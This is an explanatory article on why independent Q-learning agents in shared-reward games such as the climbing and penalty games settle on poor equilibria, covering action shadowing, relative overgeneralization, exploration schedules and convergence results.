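# Why independent Q-learning agents that cannot see each other's actions miscoordinate when mismatches are costly

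## What game are the agents playing, and what can each one see?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and comes to favour actions that have led to high rewards. Q-learning is a simple and widely used method of this kind. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and in the cooperative version they all receive the same reward, so they have nothing to compete over. But when the agents cannot see each other's actions and mismatched actions are penalised, they often settle on a safe combination that gives a lower reward than the best one available.

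The question in its present form comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), who asked in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* whether Q-learning, which has good guarantees for a single agent, still converges when several agents use it side by side, and whether it reaches the best outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) used the term "high miscoordination costs" to name the hard case, in settings where agents cannot observe one another. Two small games from the 1998 paper became the usual tests, and researchers still use them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes both, and *QSIM* (2026) includes one.

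### The game and its equilibria

A shared-reward game has a fixed set of agents, each with its own list of actions. In every round, each agent picks one action without knowing what the others are picking. Their combined choice, called the joint action, determines a single reward that every agent receives. Such games are also called common-payoff, identical-interest or team games (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The agents don't know the rewards in advance. They play the game repeatedly under the same rules, and only their estimates change from round to round.

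A joint action is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent can gain by changing only its own action. For two agents with shared reward r(x, y), the joint action (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium when r(x\*, y\*) ≥ r(x, y\*) for every action x of agent 1, and r(x\*, y\*) ≥ r(x\*, y) for every action y of agent 2. A shared-reward game with finitely many actions always has at least one equilibrium, because no change can improve on a joint action with the highest reward. Such a joint action is called an optimal equilibrium. Other equilibria may have lower rewards, because the definition considers only one agent changing its action at a time. Two agents at one of these equilibria could get the highest reward only if both changed their actions.

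Both test games have two agents with three actions each, a, b and c. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and both receive the number in the cell. The first is the climbing game:

| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | -30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria, (a, a) with a reward of 11 and (b, b) with a reward of 7, and only the first is optimal. Action c is the safe one because an agent that plays it never receives less than zero. However, (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b. Descriptions of the game are sometimes unclear about this. For example, *QSIM* counts (c, c) among the game's local optima.

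In the penalty game the cost of a mismatch is a variable, k, which is zero or negative:

| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

The game has three equilibria. Two of them, (a, a) and (c, c), are optimal and give each agent 10, while (b, b) gives each agent 2. If one agent plays a and the other plays c, both receive k. Action b is safe because its lowest payoff is zero.

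Claus and Boutilier print the actions of their agent A as columns, so their agent B corresponds to agent 1 above. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) also use the layout above in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. Which agent is which doesn't matter in the penalty game, because its table is symmetric, but it does in the climbing game, where (b, c) gives a reward of 6 and (c, b) gives 0, so the two agents are not quite in the same position. *QSIM* prints the climbing game in yet another order, with the 11 in the bottom left corner.

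### How one agent learns

A Q-learning agent keeps a number for each action, its Q-value, which is a running estimate of the reward that the action brings. The general form of the method, which Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, also tracks the state of the environment and adds in the value of the states that an action leads to. A repeated game has only one state, so there is nothing to plan for beyond the current round, and the update shrinks to

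Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

Here a is the action just played, r is the reward it brought, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The agent moves its estimate for a a fraction α of the way towards r and doesn't change the Q-values of its other actions.

Suppose agent 1 is playing the climbing game with α = 0.1 and has Q(a) = 4. It plays a, its partner plays b, and both receive -30. The new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (-30 − 4) = 4 − 3.4 = 0.6. If the partner had played a, the reward would have been 11 and the new estimate 4 + 0.1 × (11 − 4) = 4.7. The same action can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending only on what the partner does.

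With a fixed learning rate, a Q-value is a weighted average of past rewards in which older rewards count for less. If the agent instead sets α to 1/n on its nth try of an action, the Q-value is the plain average of all rewards from that action. When an agent learns alone, its Q-values converge to the true average rewards if it tries every action infinitely often and lowers its learning rate slowly enough. The usual condition is that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, which 1/n satisfies.

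That guarantee requires a fixed environment. If agent 2 always played a, agent 1 would get rewards of 11, -30 and 0 for a, b and c, and would learn to play a. If agent 2 always played c, the rewards would be 0, 6 and 5, and agent 1 would learn to play b. In either case agent 1 would be solving an ordinary single-agent problem, and Garrido-Merchán shows that this equivalence is exact while the other agents' behaviour is fixed. But agent 2 is also learning, so its behaviour changes while agent 1 is still estimating the rewards that result from it, and the single-agent proof no longer applies.

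### How an agent explores

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could miss a better one after a single unlucky try. It therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that it doesn't currently estimate to be best. Two rules for doing this are common.

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, with probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random from all its actions, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With three actions and ε = 0.3, it plays the action with the highest Q-value 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An action with a Q-value of -30 is therefore played as often as one with a Q-value just below the highest.

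Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax, takes the size of the Q-values into account. The agent plays action a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all its actions u. The parameter T is the temperature. Take Q-values of 0, 2 and 5. At T = 10 the three probabilities are about 26%, 32% and 43%, so the agent is still trying everything. At T = 1 they are about 0.6%, 5% and 95%. What counts as a high temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. For the climbing game, where rewards span 41 points, Claus and Boutilier started at a temperature of 10,000, which makes the first choices practically uniform.

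Most studies reduce exploration as learning goes on. The schedule must ensure that the agent keeps trying every action infinitely often and, in the limit, plays the action with the highest Q-value. This condition is called GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Setting ε to 1/t in round t meets both requirements, because 1/t falls to zero while its sum grows without bound. Setting ε to 1/t² fails the first requirement, because the sum is finite and so, with probability one, the agent explores only a finite number of times. With Boltzmann exploration, the agent instead lowers the temperature, slowly enough that it keeps trying every action.

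In a team, each agent's exploration adds noise to the other agents' rewards. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 52% for seven. Even after all seven agents had settled on a policy, at least one would deviate from it in about half of the rounds, and the others could detect this only through the reward.

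### What each agent records

Claus and Boutilier divide learning agents into two types by what they record each round. An independent learner records its own action and the reward, while a joint-action learner records every agent's action and the reward, so after each round it must be able to see what the others did.

Suppose agent 1 plays b in the climbing game and agent 2 plays c, for a reward of 6. In the next round, agent 1 plays b again but agent 2 plays a, and the reward is -30. If agent 1 is an independent learner, it records (b, 6) and (b, -30) and uses both to update the single value Q(b). If it is a joint-action learner, it records 6 under (b, c) and -30 under (b, a), which are separate cells in a table of nine.

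A joint-action learner has a Q-value for each of the nine joint actions, but it controls only its own action. To choose among its three actions, it counts how often its partner has played each action and weights the Q-values by those frequencies. If agent 2 has played a in 20% of past rounds, b in 30% and c in 50%, and agent 1 has learnt the rewards correctly, agent 1 values its own action b at 0.2 × (-30) + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = -0.9.

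The agents in these games all receive the same reward, so an agent that sees its own reward also sees everyone else's. The difficulty is that an independent learner does not take the other agents' actions into account. It may be unable to perceive them, or it may not know that other agents exist. It may also have the information and ignore it, as happens when someone runs a single-agent algorithm on every member of a team.

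Agents that cannot see each other's actions are worth studying because they arise in practice. *Convergence of independent adaptive learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2007) notes that for robots, which perceive their surroundings through sensors, "action recognition is often far from trivial". Even perfect sensors may not be enough, because agents see the results of an action and not the attempt. For this reason, *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) expects that full observation of actions "will likely be rare in practice". In its example, two agents try to meet on the left or on the right, and each move goes to the wrong side one time in ten. An agent that finds its partner on the right therefore cannot be sure that the partner meant to go there. In large networks, distance can also limit what agents observe. *Generalized Individual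 Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez, 2024) studies agents that can observe only those close to them.

The number of agents also affects storage. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need six Q-values each per state, or 42 for the whole team. A joint-action learner needs one for every joint action, or 6⁷ = 279,936 per state, and each of the seven agents would have to keep its own copy. With an eighth agent, the independent learners would need 48 in total and each joint-action learner almost 1.7 million. Most of those 1.7 million values would stay unlearned for a very long time, because the agents would have to try each joint action at least once to learn anything about it.

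Designers can often get around this by training the agents together in a simulator, where a central program has access to every action, and then letting them act separately. Amato describes this as the most common approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. It requires a centrally controlled training phase, so agents that must learn while deployed, without prior coordination, can only use decentralised learning.

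### Two ways to fail

Agents in a shared-reward game can fall short of the best reward in two different ways, and the word "miscoordination" tends to cover both.

The agents may settle on a poor equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its action alone but a better joint action exists. In the climbing game this is (b, b), which yields 7 instead of 11, and in the penalty game it is (b, b), which yields 2 instead of 10. Alternatively, the agents may aim for different optimal equilibria. In the penalty game, if agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays c, both receive k instead of the 10 they would get from (a, a) or (c, c). This second failure cannot arise in the climbing game, which has only one optimum.

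Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, separate the two failures by cause. They trace the first to "action shadowing", where an action that could lead to the best outcome looks worse to the agent than another action. They call the second the "equilibrium selection problem", noting that they use the term more narrowly than usual. In game theory, equilibrium selection covers the choice among all equilibria, good and bad, so it includes both failures. Matignon and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling the second failure the Pareto-selection problem.

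The second failure can greatly reduce the agents' payoff. If each agent in the penalty game tossed a fair coin between a and c, they would match half the time and get (10 + k)/2 on average. That average is 5 when k = 0 and -10 when k = -30, and for any k below -6 it is less than the 2 they would get from the safe equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that when agents pick their parts of an optimal joint action independently, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

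It is also the easier of the two to prevent. Boutilier lists three ways for agents to agree on one of several equally good joint actions: they can communicate, they can learn from repeated play, or a designer can give them a convention, such as driving on the right. In the penalty game, a simple convention such as "if two actions look equally good, take the one that comes first in the alphabet" would bring both agents to (a, a), provided that they label their actions the same way and that a and c have the highest Q-values. Independent learners often fail to meet the second condition, because a large penalty can make both a and c look worse than b.

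## Why does the best action look bad to each agent?

A large penalty can make a good action look bad because an independent learner puts every reward that follows an action into the same Q-value, whatever the partner did. Several joint actions look to the agent like a single action, which Fulda and Ventura call aliasing.

### What a Q-value measures

Fulda and Ventura write an action's Q-value in terms of the values of these joint actions:

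Qᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ p(z | xᵢ) Qᵢ(z).

Here xᵢ is one of agent i's own actions, z is a joint action, and the sum runs over all joint actions. p(z | xᵢ) is the probability that z occurs when agent i plays xᵢ, so joint actions that don't include xᵢ add nothing to the sum. Qᵢ(z) is the value agent i would give to z if it could tell z apart from other joint actions. In a repeated game with fixed rewards, this value is the reward in z's cell of the table. Because the two agents choose without seeing each other's choice, agent 1's Q-value for an action is the average of that action's row, weighted by how often agent 2 plays each column.

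Suppose agent 2 plays action a in 80% of rounds and b and c in 10% each, as it would under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.3 if a had its highest Q-value. Agent 1's value for a is then 0.8 × 11 + 0.1 × (-30) + 0.1 × 0 = 5.8. Its values for b and c are -22.7 and 0.5, so a looks best. If agent 2 instead plays c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each, agent 1's values become -1.9 for a, 2.5 for b and 4 for c. The rewards in the table are the same in both cases, so the change in agent 2's behavior alone moves a from the top of agent 1's ranking to the bottom.

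An action that gives a higher reward than every alternative, whatever the partner does, also has the highest average reward. Fulda and Ventura note that no shadowing can occur in tasks where every agent has such an action. Neither agent has one in the climbing game. Agent 1's best reply, for example, is a when agent 2 plays a, but b when agent 2 plays b.

The averaging also occurs in policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's action probabilities directly instead of choosing from a table of Q-values. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) derives the size of each adjustment, which depends on joint-action values averaged over the other agents' policies.

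### The climbing game with a random partner

At the start of learning, an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it is natural to assume that its partner picks all three equally often. Claus and Boutilier's starting temperature of 10,000 produces almost exactly this behaviour. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) consider the assumption reasonable early on but less so later, when agents come to favour the actions that have brought high rewards.

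Against such a partner, agent 1's average for a is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33. The other values follow in the same way, from the rows of the table for agent 1 and from the columns for agent 2:

| Own action | Agent 1: average | Agent 1: highest reward | Agent 2: average | Agent 2: highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | -6.33 | 11 | -6.33 | 11 |
| b | -5.67 | 7 | -7.67 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 5 | 3.67 | 6 |

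Both agents rank c first by a clear margin, although only a can lead to the payoff of 11. Agent 1 ranks a last and agent 2 ranks b last because the game is not symmetric.

Ranking the actions by highest reward changes their order, putting a first and c last for both agents. In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) call learners "average-based" if they rank actions by average reward and "maximum-based" if they rank them by highest reward. A plain Q-learner is average-based.

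More experience doesn't correct the ranking. Against a random partner, the reward from action a has a standard deviation of about 17. After ten tries, an agent's average could easily be off by five points, and a lucky run of matches could make the action look good for a while. After a thousand tries, the typical error is about half a point, and the average is close to -6.33. That estimate is accurate for a random partner, but it doesn't measure what the team could earn by coordinating on a.

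Whether a looks best to an agent depends on how often its partner plays a. If agent 2 plays a with probability p and splits the rest equally between b and c, agent 1's value for a is 11p − 15(1 − p) and its value for c is 2.5(1 − p). The value for a is higher once p exceeds 61%. For agent 2 the threshold is 65%, because its expected reward for c is higher. A partner that acts at random plays a only 33% of the time. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 analysis of the climbing game, states that the other agent must take the optimal action "frequently enough".

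The threshold also depends on what the partner does when it does not play a. If agent 2 never plays b, agent 1 prefers a once p exceeds 31%. If agent 2 never plays c, p has to exceed 73%. An agent receives −30 whenever it plays a and its partner plays b, and these rounds lower a's average the most. Each agent prefers a only if the other plays it often enough, so neither has a reason to start playing it often until the other already does. The preference for c may not last, since the partner no longer plays at random, but it moves both agents away from a.

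Plain Q-learning has no aversion to risk. The agent avoids a against a random partner only because its average payoff is lower. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents in this position as "adapting too cautiously" to their partners, which fits the outcome but not the reason for it. When the partner plays a 80% of the time and b 10% of the time, the agent prefers a, which averages 5.8, to c, which averages 0.5, even though it loses 30 in one round out of ten by playing a.

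### Three terms that researchers use

Researchers call this problem action shadowing, a shadowed equilibrium, or relative overgeneralization, and often use the terms almost interchangeably. But action shadowing refers to how an agent currently ranks its actions, while a shadowed equilibrium concerns the worst payoffs in the game. Relative overgeneralization explains the agent's ranking in terms of average payoffs.

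Under Fulda and Ventura's definition of action shadowing, an agent's action shadows a joint action if it has the highest Q-value of the agent's actions but every joint action that includes it yields less than the shadowed one. The shadowing is "maximal" if the shadowed joint action yields the most that the agent could ever get. Against a random partner in the climbing game, agent 1's action c has the highest Q-value but can yield at most 5. It therefore shadows (a, a), (b, b) and (b, c), which yield 11, 7 and 6. The shadowing of (a, a) is maximal because 11 is the highest reward in the game. Agent 2's c can yield 6, so it shadows only (a, a) and (b, b).

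Fulda and Ventura also prove that a team reaches an optimal equilibrium if three conditions hold: each agent has learned its best reply to the others, no agent's preferred action shadows a better joint action, and there is only one optimal joint action. The climbing game has only one optimum, so if both agents have learned their best replies and still earn less than its payoff of 11, shadowing must be the reason.

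Matignon and colleagues define a shadowed equilibrium using only rewards, not Q-values. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the worst reward that can follow when one agent alone changes its action is lower from the equilibrium than from that joint action. In the climbing game, the worst reward after such a change is -30 from (a, a) or (b, b), but 0 from (c, c). So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself. Neither equilibrium shadows the other, because their worst rewards are equal.

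The concept of relative overgeneralization comes from research on cooperative coevolutionary algorithms. These keep a population of candidate actions for each agent, score each candidate by the rewards it earns with candidates from the other populations, and breed new candidates from the best. In the mathematical model in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003), each candidate is paired with every member of the other population and scored by its average reward. If A is the payoff table and y lists each action's share of the other population, the scores are A·y, the same weighted average of each row that gives agent 1's Q-values. Wiegand found that populations tend to gather around actions that do fairly well in many combinations, even when another combination earns a higher reward. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*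 calls the winning candidates "jacks-of-all-trades". Wiegand expects this to happen even with perfect information, infinite populations and no noise, which agrees with the calculation above that more experience doesn't help.

A game from Panait and colleagues illustrates this effect. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 64. The reward has a broad peak of 950 where both choose 16 and a narrow peak of 1,050 where both choose 48. Averaged over all the partner's choices, the reward is about 877 for choosing 16 and about 846 for choosing 48. Small errors on the broad peak reduce the reward only slightly, so choosing 16 gives a fairly high reward for almost any choice the partner makes. The game has no severe penalties, since every combination gives a reward of at least 387.

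Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give the definition that reinforcement-learning researchers now use. Relative overgeneralization occurs when agents prefer a poor equilibrium to an optimal one because each agent's action in the poor equilibrium does better when matched with arbitrary partner actions. Their example is this game:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
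|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

For both agents, the average reward is 3.33 for a, 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, and (c, c) is an equilibrium with a reward of 7, so every part of the definition applies.

The climbing game is a standard test for relative overgeneralization, but it satisfies the definition only loosely. Its poor equilibrium is (b, b). On average, b is slightly better than a for agent 1, at -5.67 against -6.33, but worse for agent 2, at -7.67 against -6.33. Both agents prefer c, but (c, c) is not an equilibrium. The game qualifies only in the broader sense that an agent prefers an action that does well on average over one with a better best case.

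Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralization as a special case of action shadowing, and the climbing game shows why the broader term is useful. If agent 2 always plays c, agent 1 learns to prefer b. Since b can bring at most 7, it shadows (a, a). This happens even though agent 1 has made the best reply to a single partner action rather than averaging over many.

Shadowed equilibria and relative overgeneralization can also occur separately. In the penalty game with k = -1, (b, b) shadows (a, a), because a change from (a, a) can yield -1 while a change from (b, b) never yields less than 0. But against a random partner a averages 3 and b only 0.67, so each agent still prefers a to b. Wei and Luke's example has relative overgeneralization without a shadowed equilibrium. A change from (a, a) can yield 0, but so can a change from any other joint action in that table, so no joint action shadows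 (a, a). Palmer and colleagues describe relative overgeneralization as the result of a shadowed equilibrium. That description fits the climbing game but excludes Wei and Luke's example, at least when comparing joint actions rather than randomised policies.

### Why a penalty alone is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that a heavy penalty for mismatches is all it takes to hide the best action. With two agents and two actions each, it isn't. Let the agents receive R if both play the risky action, a smaller amount s if both play the other one, and k, which is lower than s, if they mismatch. If the partner plays the risky action with probability p, the two averages are

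- risky action: pR + (1 − p)k
- other action: pk + (1 − p)s

The risky action has the higher expected payoff when p(R − k) > (1 − p)(s − k), or p > (s − k)/(R + s − 2k). This threshold is always below one half, because the denominator is the sum of R − k and s − k, and R − k is larger. With R = 10, s = 2 and k = −30, the threshold is 32/72, or about 44%. A larger penalty moves it closer to 50%, but it never gets there. A random partner plays the risky action half the time, so both actions incur the penalty equally often, and the risky action leads by (R − s)/2 however large the penalty is.

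Removing one action from the climbing game illustrates this. Without c, agent 1's averages are -9.5 for a and -11.5 for b, so a looks better despite its poor average, and the same is true for agent 2. Without b, there is no penalty, and a averages 5.5 while c averages 2.5. Action a, which both agents must choose to reach the optimum, stops looking best only when all three actions are available, because b then brings the penalty and c avoids it. In the penalty game, b is the action that avoids the penalty, and it looks best to both agents once k falls below -8.

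A third action can make the best action look worst even if it is no safer than the second. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game with actions A, B and C in which the reward is 3 if both agents take A, -6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives a threshold of 6/15, or 40%, the same figure as in the paper. C is no safer than B, because both get -6 against A. But with C added, a random partner plays A a third of the time instead of half. That is below the threshold, so A goes from looking best to looking worst.

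Wei and Luke state that relative overgeneralization can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. This is right for two agents facing random partners, even if the two mismatches pay different amounts. The mismatch reward is k₁ when only agent 1 takes the risky action and k₂ when only agent 2 does. Agent 1 prefers the other action if R + k₁ < s + k₂, and agent 2 does if R + k₂ < s + k₁. Adding the two conditions gives R < s, which contradicts the assumption that R is larger, so averaging can mislead one agent but not both. For example, with R = 10, s = 8, k₁ = -20 and k₂ = 0, agent 1's averages are -5 for the risky action and 4 for the other, while agent 2's are 5 and -6.

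The rule no longer holds with three agents. Suppose each has two actions, and the team receives 10 if all three take the risky one, -30 if exactly two do, 0 if only one does and 5 if none do. The outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both equilibria. If its partners act at random, an agent that takes the risky action has a quarter chance of 10, a half chance of -30 and a quarter chance of 0, for an average of -12.5. The other action averages -6.25, so all three agents prefer the action that leads to 5, even though each has only two actions. The penalty no longer falls on both actions equally, because an agent that takes the risky action is twice as likely to incur it as one that doesn't.

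Adding agents can make the best action look bad even when no reward is negative. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a many-agent version of the climbing game in which the best action earns a high reward if every agent chooses it and nothing if only some do. If agents choose among three actions at random, the chance that all of an agent's partners choose the best one is 1 in 3 with two agents and 1 in 81 with five. In a team of five, a reward of 100 for full coordination would average about 1.2 for an agent choosing the best action, so any action that reliably gave a reward of 2 would seem better.

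## Why do the agents stay at a poor outcome once they reach it?

Early random play leads both agents to prefer c, but they don't stay at (c, c). It isn't an equilibrium, so one of them can still gain by switching. In the climbing game, these switches take the agents to (b, b), where they stop switching and get 7 instead of 11.

### From (c, c) to (b, b)

Suppose both agents play c except when they occasionally explore, so they usually receive 5. When agent 1 tries b, it receives 6, so after enough trials its Q-value for b overtakes its Q-value for c, and it switches to b. Agent 2 has no reason to switch first, because both a and b give it 0 while agent 1 plays c.

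Once agent 1 plays b, agent 2 receives 6 for playing c, -30 for a and 7 for b, so it also moves to b. The agents have now reached an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its action alone.

Claus and Boutilier reported this path in 1998. Their plots cover 2,500 rounds and show two learners that start at (c, c), move to (b, c) when agent 1 switches, and then to (b, b) when agent 2 follows. Claus and Boutilier don't specify which type of learner produced the plots, but they expect the same behaviour from independent learners and joint-action learners.

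In a best-reply path, one agent at a time switches to its best response. In the climbing game, the path can reach (a, a) only if at least one agent is already playing a. From (c, c), (b, c) and (c, b), every best-reply path ends at (b, b). Both agents have learned from early experience to avoid a, so best replies alone won't bring them to the optimum.

The switches can take a long time. Suppose agent 1 has tried each action 100 times against a random partner and uses a learning rate of 1/n, so its Q-values are plain averages. Its value for b is then about -5.67. If agent 2 now always plays c, each further trial of b gives a reward of 6, but agent 1 needs about 1,070 trials to raise the average above 5, the reward it gets from c. At one trial every 30 rounds, that takes about 32,000 rounds. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, 24 trials are enough. Claus and Boutilier warn that falling exploration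 slows each switch further, because the agent tries the better action less often.

### Why neither agent returns to a

Suppose both agents have reached (b, b) and use epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. On average, each plays b in 28 rounds out of 30, and a and c in one round each. When agent 1 tries a, agent 2 is therefore 28 times as likely to play b as a. Agent 1's average reward for a is (11 − 28 × 30 + 0)/30 = −27.6, while its average for b is 5.7.

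Both agents play a in only one round out of 900, and they receive 11 in that round. In 28 of the other rounds, agent 1 plays a while agent 2 plays b, and agent 1 receives -30 each time. Agent 1 can't tell that the 11 came from a different joint action, so the 11 only slightly raises its very low average for a.

A lucky run is unlikely to change the ranking. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 19 rewards of 11 in a row to raise a Q-value from -27.6 to above 5.7. While agent 2 prefers b, each trial of a has a 1 in 30 chance of earning 11, so the chance of 19 in a row is about 1 in 10²⁸.

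These figures explain why neither agent returns to a, but at this exploration rate the agents don't quite stay at (b, b) either, because agent 2 averages 5.53 for b and 5.77 for c. When agent 1 explores a, agent 2 receives -30 for playing b but 0 for playing c, and this difference outweighs the extra point that b usually earns. At ε = 0.05, b has the higher average, at 6.27 compared with 5.88 for c.

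If the exploration rate stays fixed and the Q-values settle close to the true averages, the poor outcome that persists depends on that rate:

| Exploration rate ε | Poor outcome that persists | Reward when neither agent deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.1% | (b, b) | 7 |
| 8.1% to 12% | (b, c) | 6 |
| Above 12% | (c, c) | 5 |

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) calls such outcomes ε-greedy Nash equilibria. In these, each agent's preferred action is its best one, given that all agents keep exploring at rate ε. The joint action (b, c) isn't a Nash equilibrium of the climbing game, but it is an ε-greedy one when each agent explores 10% of the time. The optimum (a, a) is an ε-greedy equilibrium at any exploration rate below 52%, so agents that reached it could explore far more than agents at (b, b) without drifting away.

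More exploration moves the agents from the poor outcomes in the table to safer ones with lower rewards, but in a game with two actions, enough exploration can remove the poor equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives the difference in average payoff between two actions when a partner plays its less-preferred action with probability ε/2, where ε is the exploration rate. By the same calculation, the poor equilibrium persists until ε reaches 89% in a shared-reward game that gives 10 for matching on the risky action, 2 for matching on the other and -30 for a mismatch. Above that rate, the partner plays the risky action by accident so often that it has the higher average payoff, and only the better equilibrium remains. Such a high rate is hardly practical, and in the climbing game no rate has this effect, because the agents also explore the third action.

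### Learning while the partner learns

The single-agent guarantee for Q-learning holds only while an agent's partners keep their behaviour fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows in Proposition 7.11 that the agent's optimal policy is then a best response to the others.

When an agent's partners are also learning, the average reward for an action changes over time, a problem called non-stationarity. At ε = 0.05, for instance, agent 2 averages -0.4 for b while agent 1 prefers c, but 6.27 once agent 1 prefers b. The rewards agent 2 received for b before that change are then poor evidence of what b will earn.

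The proposition also covers partners whose behaviour depends on a finite internal memory. An agent that cannot see this memory faces a partially observable problem, in which the same action can have different results for reasons it cannot see. A learning partner creates much the same problem, because its Q-values determine what it will do and are hidden from the other agent.

The agents stay at (b, b) because b is the best response to a partner that plays b, and each agent has learned this correctly. Non-stationarity removes the single-agent guarantee, but it doesn't keep the agents there. Once both have settled at (b, b), their behaviour hardly changes, so each faces nearly the kind of stable problem that Q-learning can solve.

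Exploration keeps disturbing the estimates after preferences have settled. The probability that at least one of n agents explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 19% for two agents at ε = 0.1. An exploring agent can still pick its preferred action by chance, so the probability that at least one agent deviates is lower, at 1 − (28/30)² = 13%.

When a partner explores, an agent that sees only the reward may respond as if the partner had changed its policy. Its response can then disrupt the other agents' learning. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem.

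At (b, b), a single exploratory action by one agent can be enough to change the other's preference. Suppose ε is 0.05, the learning rate is fixed at 0.1, and agent 2's Q-values are at their averages of 6.27 for b and 5.88 for c. If agent 1 tries c once while agent 2 plays b, both receive 0, and agent 2's value for b falls to 5.64. Agent 2 now prefers c, even though agent 1 will probably return to b in the next round. Agent 2 needs two or three more trials of b to prefer it again. With a fixed learning rate, the agents can therefore move back and forth between poor outcomes without getting closer to (a, a).

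In larger teams, exploration can also break up the best outcome. Consider a version of the climbing game in which the team receives 11 if everyone plays a and 0 if anyone plays c. If nobody plays c but some agents play a and others b, the team receives -30. Suppose everyone already prefers a and explores with ε = 0.1. An agent playing a then averages 9.3 in a team of two, 4.9 in a team of five, and slightly less than zero in a team of ten, where c looks better because it always gives 0.

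### How falling exploration and learning rates freeze the outcome

Lowering the exploration rate reduces this noise, but it also makes a joint move to the optimum less likely. Under the schedule ε = 1/t, for example, each agent keeps trying every action forever. While both agents prefer b, each tries a with probability 1/(3t) in round t.

However, the probability that both agents try a in round t is 1/(9t²). Even if the agents preferred b from the first round and played forever, they would try (a, a) an average of about 0.18 times. If they have not tried it by round 1,000, they will try it an average of about 0.0001 times after that. Each agent can therefore try all of its own actions infinitely often while the team hardly ever tries the best joint action.

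As the learning rate falls, the few remaining unexpected rewards become less likely to change the agents' preferences. After 1,000 trials of b, an agent that uses plain averages lowers its estimate by only about 0.04 when it receives -30 instead of 7. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the same reward would lower the estimate by 3.7.

Boltzmann exploration also makes it harder to leave a poor outcome, because an agent rarely tries an action with a low Q-value. If an agent values b at 7 and still values a at -6.33, the average reward from random play, then at a temperature of 1 it tries a about once in 600,000 rounds. If it has since learned that a earns -30 when its partner plays b, the probability falls to about 1 in 10¹⁶. The agent would have to try a to find out whether its partner had changed, but its low estimate makes that very unlikely.

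### What the convergence theorems promise

Claus and Boutilier prove (Theorem 1) that the probability that the agents play an equilibrium in a given round approaches 1 over time, for both independent learners and joint-action learners. This holds if the learning rates meet the usual single-agent condition, exploration is GLIE, and every action always has a nonzero probability.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the climbing game, it would hold whether the agents always ended up at (b, b) or always at (a, a).

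Claus and Boutilier support the theorem with an argument they call somewhat informal. To leave an equilibrium, the agents generally need many exploratory moves close together, which becomes ever less likely as exploration falls. If they are not at an equilibrium, at least one agent can gain by switching, and it will eventually gather enough evidence to switch while the others stay put. Repeated switches then follow a best-reply path to an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier don't work out in detail how the Q-values change while several agents learn at once, which is where the single-agent proof fails.

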